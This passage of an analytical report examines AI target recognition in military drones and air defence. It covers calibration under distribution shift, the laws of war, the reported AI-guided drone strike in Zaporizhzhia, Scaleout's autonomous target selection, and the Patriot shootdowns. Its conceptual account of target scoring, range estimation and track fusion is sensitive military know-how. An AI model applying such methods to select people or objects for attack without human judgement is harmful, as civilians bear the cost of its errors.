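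Unfamiliar conditions can also raise a classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose an infrared camera sees a tractor on a mild evening, and a two-label classifier wrongly scores "armoured vehicle" 1 point above the other label, which gives it 73 percent confidence. On a freezing night, the warm engine stands out more sharply. If the stronger contrast doubles both raw scores, the lead grows to 2 points and the confidence to 88 percent, though the answer is still wrong. Software that adjusts every image to the same contrast would prevent this increase in confidence.

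*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general version of this result. The theorem covers networks that use the ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its raw scores change linearly within each one. If an input keeps moving away from the training data in one direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 100 percent. This happens in almost every direction, under a very mild condition on the network.

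The theorem doesn't directly apply to cameras, however, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a picture can be from the training data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that another cause mattered more in their experiments. By its final layer, a network has reduced each picture to a list of numbers that summarise the picture's features. Unfamiliar pictures often produce lists similar to those of training pictures. If an ambulance and a truck produce nearly the same list, the network will be about as confident about the ambulance as about a real truck.

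Pearce and colleagues also found that softmax confidence has modest success at picking out unfamiliar inputs, so it has some value as a warning. The later section on detecting unreliable data covers better methods.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. If every answer in the Air Force test had carried 90 percent confidence and 25 percent of them had been right, the error would have been 0.65.

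Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested image classifiers on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. A common fix called temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, which engineers choose using data similar to the training data. It worked well when the distortion was slight, but calibration error rose significantly with stronger distortion. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better as distortion increased, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

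Newer models trained on overhead imagery have not solved the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 image encoders, the part of a model that turns a picture into features. Some were trained on satellite or aerial images and others on everyday photographs. On two sets of colour images, both groups had a calibration error of about 0.02 in clear conditions. At the third level of simulated cloud, the error rose to 0.25 for the encoders trained on everyday photographs and to 0.44 for those trained on overhead images.

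The features from encoders trained on overhead images changed less under cloud, even though they lost just as much useful information. This fits the explanation from Pearce and colleagues, since a clouded picture whose features still resemble those of a clear one will get a similar confidence score. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy across the models was only 15 percent, yet their confidence scores stayed so high that a rule to discard low-confidence answers would have discarded almost none. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several networks counteracted the decline. However, these models classified whole scenes and land types rather than searching for vehicles.

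Detectors are often, but not always, overconfident under distribution shift. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors for self-driving cars. The YOLO detectors, fast models that find and label objects in a single pass, kept their calibration error at or below 0.03 in both clear and bad weather. Slower two-stage detectors and transformer-based detectors had larger calibration errors outside their training conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in new settings, notes that models can also become underconfident, and that whether they are over- or underconfident can depend on the object's class and size.

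A low calibration error can also hide missed objects, because a detector assigns confidence only to the boxes it draws. If it finds 10 of 100 trucks in fog and gives those 10 sensible confidence scores, it looks well calibrated even though it missed 90. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from two earlier studies that distribution shift harms detectors mainly through missed objects, and that recalibration can repair the confidence scores while accuracy continues to fall.

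*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that methods for adapting a model to new surroundings without new labels tend to improve its accuracy but worsen its calibration (how closely its confidence matches how often it is right). An army that updates its software with unlabelled winter footage should therefore recheck the model's confidence scores as well as its accuracy, which requires at least some labelled winter footage.

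### Civilian detectors on military footage

Since military footage is scarce, developers might use detectors trained on civilian images. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested this approach with eight families of publicly available detectors: six versions of YOLO and two transformer-based designs, RT-DETR and D-FINE. The researchers, from European defence companies and research institutes, used a new, private dataset called STORE, so none of the detectors could have seen the test data in training.

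STORE contains 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles labelled by hand. The vehicles include T-72 tanks, self-propelled howitzers and armoured personnel carriers, as well as civilian cars and vans. Drones filmed the air-to-ground footage at a military site in Fontevraud, France, and cameras filmed the ground-to-ground footage near Kongsberg, Norway.

The team ran each detector in two conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the detector had no further training, and the team translated its original labels into "person" or "vehicle". In the fine-tuned condition, the team first trained the detector further on VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs. VisDrone has the right viewpoint but contains no tanks.

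The team measured average precision, which is a detector's precision averaged over different levels of recall. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the detector's box and the human-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The table gives results, in percent, for the largest or best-performing versions of some of the detectors.

| Detector | Air-to-ground, zero-shot | Air-to-ground, fine-tuned | Ground-to-ground, zero-shot | Ground-to-ground, fine-tuned |
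|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR R50 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| RT-DETR R101 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |
| D-FINE M | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| YOLO-World X | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| YOLO11 X | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLOv5 L | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |

Training on civilian drone footage made every detector perform better on images taken from the air and worse on images taken from the ground. YOLO11 gained 5.5 points on aerial images and lost 16.1 on ground images. An army that fine-tunes a detector for its drones should not assume that it will still work on ground vehicles.

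The detectors did worst on small objects, meaning those with an area of no more than 32 by 32 pixels, which is how a vehicle may look to a distant drone. On a stricter measure that also rewards closely fitting boxes, no detector reached 10 percent for small objects seen from the air. YOLOv5 reached 58.9 percent on the same measure for large objects across both settings.

The scores partly understate the detectors' ability. Some human-drawn boxes included a tank's gun barrel while the detector's box did not, and the poor overlap lowered the score even though the detector had found the tank. But the task was also easier than real targeting because the team merged all vehicles into one class. A detector could score perfectly without distinguishing a howitzer from a delivery van.

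Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military footage is still crucial. The low scores make this plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since no detector received such training. The experiment also did not measure how well the same detectors find equally small civilian vehicles, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from distribution shift and how much from tiny, half-hidden objects. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so differences between the aerial and ground results could reflect snow or terrain as well as the camera's height.

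### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes that a moving aircraft collects along its path into a detailed image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud, so it avoids some causes of covariate shift that affect cameras. But a vehicle's radar image depends heavily on the angle of view, because different edges and corners reflect the radar pulses at different angles. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, note that even a small change in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle produce the strongest echoes.

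Zhou and colleagues find in their review that recognition software does extremely well on the standard test, MSTAR, but much less well outside it. MSTAR uses radar images of ten types of military vehicle, collected in the 1990s. Reported accuracy rose from 90 percent for one method in 2001 to 99.95 percent for another in 2025. In the usual version of the test, the radar is pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images, so the software barely has to cope with a new angle. The reviewers report that models often do worse when the angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor changes, and they conclude that high scores often reflect tuning to one dataset.

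*ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a newer benchmark, measures the effects of several of these changes. It used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, then tested ten recognition methods on identifying the vehicle type. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 percent of the time. The table gives the best result any method achieved.

| What differed between training and test | Best accuracy |
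|---|---|
| Nothing deliberate: similar conditions | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% |
| Angle below the horizontal | 43.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 29.0% |

Switching to a new frequency band lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, so a change in sensor settings need not cause a large loss. However, both bands had the same fine resolution, and moving to a satellite or a coarser radar could lower accuracy more. Changes in viewpoint and scene lowered it far more. The method that best handled changes in the downward angle was trained on images taken at 15 degrees, and its accuracy was 63.2 percent at 30 degrees, 45.1 percent at 45 degrees and 21.3 percent at 60 degrees.

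Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, investigated why a new scene reduces recognition accuracy so much. In one experiment, Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image, then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time on MSTAR, where guessing would give 10 percent, and 63.3 percent of the time on ATRNet-STAR. It could evidently identify each vehicle from the surrounding ground, perhaps because of how the teams had collected the images.

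The background stops being a useful clue when the drone flies somewhere else. On scenes that were not in the training data, a network given the full image was right 22.8 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for one given only a square around the vehicle, so the background was misleading the first network. But removing most of the background recovered only 8 percentage points, and both networks had scored above 94 percent on familiar scenes. Most of the loss must have another cause, such as trees and buildings that hide part of the vehicle or change its echoes.

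More varied training data can reduce accuracy if the total number of images is fixed. With 230 training images per vehicle type, Shaya found average accuracies of 57, 39 and 26 percent when the nearest training angle was 15, 30 and 45 degrees from the test angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For a test at 45 degrees, training only at 30 degrees gave 71.0 percent accuracy, while splitting the images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9 percent. Collecting many more images at every angle might well help, but the experiment did not test that.

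An army's image library is likely to be uneven, with some vehicles photographed from many angles and others from only a few. Shaya imitated this by training the network on 60-degree images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types, but only 15-degree images of the other ten. When tested on 60-degree images of those ten types, the network recognised just 9.0 percent and labelled 89.5 percent as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate the steep angle with those 30. It had recognised 22.4 percent when it was trained without 60-degree images of any vehicle.

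Meanwhile, it recognised the 30 well-covered types 68.6 percent of the time, so an operator who tested it only on those vehicles could easily believe that it worked at that angle. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, although the published results count labels and do not include confidence scores. All the vehicles in the experiment were civilian. If a military library covered tanks and missile launchers from every angle but some civilian trucks from only one, the software could mislabel those trucks as tanks or launchers in the same way.

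## Recognising an object and identifying a lawful target

Better training data would prevent many wrong labels, but a drone can label everything correctly and still make an unlawful attack. "The drone identified its target" can mean that the software found an object of a class it learned in training, such as a tank. It can also mean that this tank is the one the commander intended to attack, or that attacking it now is lawful, given who is nearby. A high score on a recognition test supports only the first of these claims.

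Suppose a drone's software recognises T-72 tanks perfectly. A commander sends the drone to destroy the T-72 that has been shelling a bridge, and it finds three T-72s. All three get the same correct label, so the label can't show which one shelled the bridge. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so the label doesn't even show which side a tank belongs to. Now suppose the drone picks the right tank, and a full bus stops beside it. An attack that was lawful a minute ago may now be unlawful, but the tank's label was correct before the bus arrived and is still correct, so more accurate labelling can't distinguish the two situations.

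A strike on the wrong tank may still be lawful if the tank belongs to the enemy. An object's identity matters most when the case for attacking it depends on facts about that particular object. In August 2021, a US drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because intelligence had linked such a car to a planned bombing. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of US Central Command, called it a mistake. People made this error, and software that recognised cars perfectly would not have prevented it, because the car was a white Corolla.

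### What an attacker needs to know

The main legal rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, so recognising an enemy tank is strong evidence that it is a lawful target. A house, a van or a petrol station usually qualifies only through its use, which its shape doesn't reveal.

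The same rule protects medics, as well as soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, even though they may wear the same uniform as lawful targets. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A single picture might look the same in all four cases. This limits both software and a human pilot watching a video feed, although the pilot can decide to keep watching or ask a patrol to take a closer look.

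The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to estimate both, and the treaty gives no formula for comparing them. The advantage depends partly on the commander's plans. Destroying a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a column of troops gives a far greater advantage than destroying one that has broken down, though the two may look identical from the air.

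Precaution means doing everything feasible to check that the target is military and choosing the weapon, method and time that will cause the least civilian harm. The attacker must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

| Rule | Information needed | What a camera may miss |
|---|---|---|
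| Distinction | What an object is used for, and whether a person is a fighter who can still fight | Rockets inside a delivery van, or a soldier lying unconscious |
| Proportionality | How many civilians the weapon could harm, and what the attack would achieve | Families in a basement, or the commander's plan for the next day |
| Precaution | What has changed since the decision, and whether another weapon or time would do less harm | A school about to let its pupils out, or a smaller weapon available nearby |

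Under these rules, whether a strike is lawful depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected at the time, so civilian deaths, or their absence, are not enough to determine this. Investigators therefore need to know what the attacker was aiming at as well as what the weapon hit.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators said the drone had no human pilot, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the newspaper that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone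 with this kind of AI guidance killing civilians.

In the Ukrainian account, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and it navigated by matching landmarks to stored images of the terrain. Near the station, it selected its exact target by searching for a type of object it had been trained to recognise, most likely propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a nearby building and never reached its target.

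Several pieces of evidence support different parts of this account. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. This makes it very unlikely that a pilot was steering by radio. However, a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, so the finding doesn't show that software picked the target.

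Investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run recognition software. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. Bondar called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the computer might have been used only to match terrain images, and The Insider notes that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile. The code on the unencrypted computer is stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials say it showed which types of target the drone was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

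It is not certain that this code came from the drone that killed the three people, because that drone exploded. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukraine analysed computers from drones that did not explode on landing. Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. Ukraine had found similar drones before the attack and says that Russia had been testing them in the city since May, so the fatal drone was probably of the same kind. Apart from Nvidia's confirmation, the technical findings come only from Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

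Nobody has reported a recognition failure. The drone may have correctly recognised the propane tanks, or it may have crashed before its camera could see them. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality. Distribution shift between simulated and real tanks was therefore a risk, but there is no sign that it caused these deaths.

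The immediate cause was a guidance failure. A winged drone can't stop in the air or turn on the spot. The radius of its tightest level turn is v² / (g tan φ), where v is its speed, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and φ is its bank angle. At 25 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, the radius is about 64 metres. Such a drone would have to fly forward about 41 metres to move 15 metres to one side, so software that detected a wide building 30 metres ahead would have done so too late to avoid it.

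People mostly chose the target. They sent the drone to a petrol station in a city and trained it to look for propane tanks. According to local air defence officials, Russia had been aiming test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. A recruitment centre may well be a military objective. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and attacking one is lawful only if it contributes to military action, for instance by fuelling army vehicles. Kramer reports that Russia's reasons for choosing these targets are unclear.

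If the station had no military use, the attack was already unlawful when the drone took off. If it did have one, the operators still had to consider what exploding propane tanks would do to customers and neighbours. A drone that worked perfectly might have killed more people than the crash did. Making the strike more accurate through better recognition and guidance would not have made it lawful.

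The missing antenna also matters for precaution. Bubynets was running away when the drone came down, and no pilot was watching who could have seen her and steered it away. Software could do this only if its developers had trained it to detect people and abort, but the code Ukrainian officials described was for finding things to attack.

### A boundary drawn on a map

In the Swedish trial, people limited the drone's choice in advance. In January 2026, the drone flew over a snowy test range at Karlskoga using software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. It found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). People had defined the mission and pressed the start button, and a standby pilot never had to step in.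 Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn.

Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration in which a screen shows the abbreviation for a military vehicle and an identification probability of 89 percent. The drone then fires automatically. The figure is at best the probability that the label is correct, and it does not measure whether the attack is lawful.

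Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a system works. It describes tests at Karlskoga with a different drone and different target vehicles, so it may not be an account of the same flight. A small YOLO detector labels objects in each video frame. The software then estimates how far away each object is from its apparent size, using the formula

distance = f × W / w,

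where W is the real width of that class of object, w is its width in the image in pixels, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A wrong label therefore causes a wrong position as well. If f is 1,000, a van 2 metres wide and 100 metres away appears 20 pixels wide. If the software mistakes it for an armoured vehicle 3 metres wide, it places the van 150 metres away.

Scaleout reports that a single frame gave errors of 0.5 to 5 percent, and that averaging many frames, with more weight given to high-confidence detections, brought the estimated position to within 1 to 2 metres of the target. A weighted formula then scores every object the drone has found, and the one with the highest score becomes the target. Unless engineers also set a minimum score, the system will select a target even when a commander would choose to attack nothing. Engineers could subtract points for people nearby,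 but the software would have to detect those people, and someone would have to decide in advance how many points to subtract for each person.

If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit when it detects the target again with enough confidence. A launcher driving at 10 metres per second could move 300 metres while hidden for 30 seconds, and the drone might then pursue another launcher of the same type. Scaleout's software also stores the time and confidence of the last sighting to help determine whether to continue the pursuit, which could reduce this risk but not remove it.

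A boundary is useful because it doesn't depend on recognition. Before attacking, the software checks whether the target's estimated position is inside the permitted area. If the check works, the software won't attack a bus outside the permitted area, even if it mistakes the bus for a launcher.

How well this protects people near the line depends on the accuracy of the drone's position estimates and the reach of its weapon. For example, if a target's estimated position can be wrong by up to 35 metres and the weapon's fragments are dangerous up to 50 metres from the explosion, the line has to be at least 85 metres from the nearest house. That margin covers only deliberate attacks. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed people when it hit the wall, which it had not selected as a target, so a boundary on target selection would not have prevented the crash.

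A geographic boundary protects civilians inside it only if the person who drew it was right about who would be there. Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the hardest technical problem is telling a soldier from a medic, or a military truck from a civilian one, which is why location matters so much. On a stretch of the front line emptied of civilians, a commander can more easily assume that anyone moving is hostile. A well-placed boundary could also raise a detector's precision, since targets would make up a larger share of the objects in view, but this benefit disappears if residents return to collect their belongings.

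Even a correct boundary doesn't show which people inside it are protected. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a report that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten autonomous quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that the drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. A later article in the journal (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. If the instructions were as reported, a medic or a surrendering soldier in the drones' path would have had no protection.

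The Norwegian Army's first swarm drones offer a more cautious way to use a search area. *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from Norway's defence research establishment (FFI), describes how a swarm could find all the enemy targets in a large area, after which "the operator decides what should happen." The operator may still not know who is nearby, but can at least try to find out before each attack. This requires a working radio link, and armies want autonomous drones largely because jamming can cut that link.

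### The comparison with soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that even imperfect software should save lives if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would in the same situations. According to Kramer, some experts go further and say that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons. They argue that an artillery shell falls on whatever is below it, whereas a weapon with a camera can make a decision before it strikes.

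Soldiers can misidentify people even with good information. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the platoon fired at the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

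Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it make the decision. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean, but that in close combat on the ground AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do," because it computes and does not judge. The incident is awkward evidence for this conclusion, since human judgement failed. It does support Ramos's narrower point that software can help people notice their mistakes.

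One incident is also not enough to estimate an error rate, and the argument for machines depends on comparing human and machine error rates in the same conditions. A tired platoon under fire is working in difficult conditions, so a fair comparison would test the software on equally difficult scenes. It would also have to count unlawful attacks, not just wrong labels, because a drone could correctly recognise every propane tank in Zaporizhzhia and still attack one unlawfully.

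A lower error rate could still mean more deaths if cheap drones lead to more attacks. If soldiers choose the wrong target in 5 percent of 100 attacks, they make 5 mistakes. Software that chooses the wrong target in 2 percent of 1,000 attacks makes 20 mistakes.

Software mistakes are also more likely to happen together, because drones with the same model share its blind spots, much as identical sensors fail together. Suppose an army makes 1,000 targeting decisions in each of 50 areas. Soldiers are wrong 5 percent of the time everywhere, so they make 50 mistakes in each area. The software makes no mistakes in 49 areas but gets all 1,000 decisions wrong in the fiftieth, where farmers use an unusual kind of trailer.

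| | Soldiers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in each of 49 areas | 50 | 0 |
| Mistakes in the fiftieth area | 50 | 1,000 |
| Total mistakes | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Overall error rate | 5% | 2% |

The software does better on average, but it is a disaster for the people in the fiftieth area, and an army that tested it only in the other 49 would have no warning. The speed of modern campaigns makes this worse. The US used 2,000 munitions against Iran in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. Faulty software choosing targets at that rate would direct about 125 munitions if its operators took six hours to notice the problem.

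Scaleout admits that Arctic conditions, camouflage and new kinds of target will degrade its models over time. It proposes that each ground station train the model on its own unit's data and share only the changes, which go into a common model for every unit. If one battalion trains its model to recognise a new kind of camouflage, the others benefit in the next training cycle. An error could spread in the same way, for example if a battalion mislabels farm trailers as rocket launchers. An army can at least correct a known fault in every drone with one update, which it can't do with soldiers.

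Human mistakes are not always independent either. A false intelligence report can mislead a whole chain of command, and in Ramos's case several observers agreed and were wrong. The fleet-wide objection therefore doesn't prove that machines are worse than soldiers, but it does mean that average error rates are not enough to compare them. Armies also need to know how bad the worst case is and how quickly they could stop it.

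The comparison also leaves out a soldier who uses software as a check. In a veto arrangement, a person selects the target and the drone can call off the attack if it detects a crowd or loses track of the vehicle. If the software detects a crowd that isn't there, the army usually loses only a chance to strike. The arrangement keeps the main advantage over artillery shells that the experts in Kramer's report claim, without letting the software choose what to attack. It would not have helped in Zaporizhzhia if the drone had hit the wall before its software could react, and it cannot make up for a person who selects an unlawful target.

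## When records disagree about what is in the air

The observers who misled Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan all agreed with one another, but air defence crews and air traffic managers often have sources that disagree, even when each one is working properly. A data discrepancy is a conflict between two sources that nobody can act on at the same time, though each may be accurate by its own standards.

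A drone flying 100 metres above a plateau that is 300 metres above sea level may report its height above the ground, 100 metres, while a radar reports its height above the sea, 400 metres. Software that compares the two numbers without converting them will show two drones, or one drone 300 metres from its true position. A better altimeter would not prevent this error, because both measurements are already correct.

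Two flights can also share a call sign, the name a controller uses for a flight on the radio. Terpstra (2026), in *‘Could have been disastrous’*, reports that two American Airlines flights with the same call sign converged near Phoenix early on 14 August 2026. Both pilots could have acted on an instruction meant for one of them. A program that matched records by call sign alone would have treated the two airliners as one.

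### How reports become tracks

An air defence system receives reports from its own radar, other units' radars and the aircraft themselves. Each report gives a position at one moment, and some include an identity. Software must match reports that describe the same aircraft and combine them into tracks.

The reports describe different moments, so the software first converts them to a common time. If an aircraft was at position x₀ with velocity v at time t₀, its estimated position at a later time t is x₀ + v(t − t₀). This works only if the report includes the time of the measurement. If the software uses the time when the message arrived instead, every delay becomes a position error. The formula also assumes that the aircraft flies straight. A jet that starts turning at three times the acceleration of gravity will be about 235 metres from its predicted position after four seconds.

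All the positions also have to be aligned to the same coordinate system and read in the format they were written in. A radar whose north mark is one degree out misplaces an aircraft 60 kilometres away by about 1,050 metres. If one system writes a latitude as 29 degrees 30.50 minutes north and another reads it as 29 degrees, 30 minutes and 50 seconds, the aircraft's recorded position shifts about 620 metres north.

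The next step, association, is matching reports to tracks. The software usually considers a report for a track only if it falls within a maximum distance of that track, called a gate. The right gate size depends on how accurate the sources are. If two sources each have a typical error of 150 metres in each direction on the map, a 600-metre gate wrongly separates about 2 percent of the pairs of reports that describe the same aircraft.

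When several reports fall inside the gates of several tracks, matching each report to its nearest track can go wrong. Suppose each gate is 600 metres, report 1 is 100 metres from track A and 200 metres from track B, and report 2 is 150 metres from A and 700 metres from B. If the software gives report 1 to A, only B is left for report 2, which is outside B's gate. The software then starts a new track for an aircraft that doesn't exist. If it minimises the total distance instead, it gives report 1 to B and report 2 to A, and both reports are within the gates.

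After matching two reports, the software merges them into one estimate, usually an average that gives more weight to the more accurate source. The standard weight is 1/σ², where σ is the source's typical error. An aircraft's own satellite position, with an error of 30 metres, gets 100 times the weight of a radar position with an error of 300 metres. This weighting is sensible unless the satellite position is old. If it lags 1,000 metres behind the aircraft and is still matched with the radar report, it shifts the merged position back by about 990 metres.

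Merging can also make the software underestimate its error. Averaging two independent reports, each with an error of 200 metres, reduces the error to about 141 metres. But if one radar's report reaches the system twice, once directly and once through an allied network, the error is still 200 metres. Software that treats the copy as an independent report will narrow its gate and may reject the next accurate report. More sharing makes such copies more common, so messages have to record which sensor made each measurement.

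Finally, the software or an operator gives the track an identity, such as friendly, hostile or unknown. The evidence may be a reply to an IFF challenge, a match with a flight plan, a message from another unit or a pilot's sighting. The identity belongs to the track rather than the aircraft, so a mistake in association can leave the aircraft without its identity or give that identity to something else.

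### How a late message creates an unknown aircraft

Suppose a friendly jet is flying east at 250 metres per second. An allied radar has identified it and sends its position, labelled "friendly", to an air defence battery. The message takes four seconds to arrive. By then the jet is 1,000 metres further east, where the battery's own radar detects it. The battery's software treats each reported position as current when the report arrives, and merges only reports within 600 metres of each other. It therefore draws a friendly track at the jet's old position and a second, unidentified track at its current one.

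Many systems wait for several mismatched reports in a row before they start a new track. This filters out random errors but not a steady delay, because every position the allied radar reports is 1,000 metres behind the aircraft. The battery can still correct the mistake if it challenges the unidentified track by IFF and receives a valid reply, but the duplicate track becomes dangerous if the reply also fails.

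With a 600-metre gate, a report on a jet flying at 250 metres per second can be at most 2.4 seconds late (600 ÷ 250) and still match. A report on a small drone flying at 25 metres per second can be 24 seconds late, so a network that works well for drones may fail for jets.

A wider gate would merge the jet's two tracks, but it would also catch other aircraft. If 20 aircraft are scattered at random over a square 20 kilometres across, the chance that at least one lies within 600 metres of a given point on the map is about 5 percent, compared with about 30 percent for 1,500 metres. If one of those aircraft is hostile, the battery could merge its track with the jet's and label it friendly. Time stamps are the better fix, because the battery could use them to move the late position forward by 1,000 metres and keep the narrow gate.

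| Fault | What the software does | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| A position arrives late | Places the aircraft where it used to be | Two tracks, one of them unidentified |
| Two systems use different coordinates | Shifts one set of reports | Duplicate tracks, or one aircraft merged with its neighbour |
| Position updates go missing | Drops the track, then starts a new one | An aircraft that was friendly a minute ago and is now unknown |
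| A unit never shares its flight plan | Tracks the aircraft correctly but finds no match | One accurate track with no identity |

Software can produce the last of these faults even when every calculation is correct, and armies have trouble preventing it because their plans change so fast. *Coalition Airspace Management and Deconfliction* (Griffith, Wilson-Smith et al., 2008) describes how US-led forces share plans. A daily air tasking order assigns missions, and an airspace control order lists the blocks of air those missions will use and when. Staff issue the tasking order 12 hours before it takes effect. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a single day's airspace order could list more than 1,200 blocks, and staff amended it 12 times a day on average.

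If each amendment took 30 minutes to reach a missile battery, that battery would be working from an out-of-date order for six hours of every 24, and it could not tell when. Griffith and colleagues, who worked on planning software at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, also found that once airspace managers had published the order, they could not see whether anyone was using a block of airspace. Small hand-launched drones often did not appear in the plans.

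### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot. Griffith and colleagues link friendly-fire deaths in the Iraq War partly to difficulty distributing airspace information fast enough to keep up with the fighting.

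The British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, based on its flight path. The inquiry thought the criteria for that classification were too broad. The battery challenged the Tornado by IFF but received no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the surrounding air traffic.

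People therefore decided to fire based on a label that software had chosen. They had about a minute and believed that the missile was heading towards them. Nearly everything they knew about the object came from the system that had mislabelled it.

Better data sharing would probably have saved the Tornado. Allied controllers knew it was returning to base, and a friendly track at the same place on the battery's screen would have contradicted the missile label. It is less clear whether sharing would have saved the Hornet. The crew that fired on it also thought it was a missile, and a shared track helps only if the software or the operator connects it with the object on the screen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later concluded that US forces were a long way from routinely sharing and matching their tracks. It also criticised how automatically Patriot operated, so it did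 not regard better links as a complete remedy.

### Tower 22 and the friendly drone

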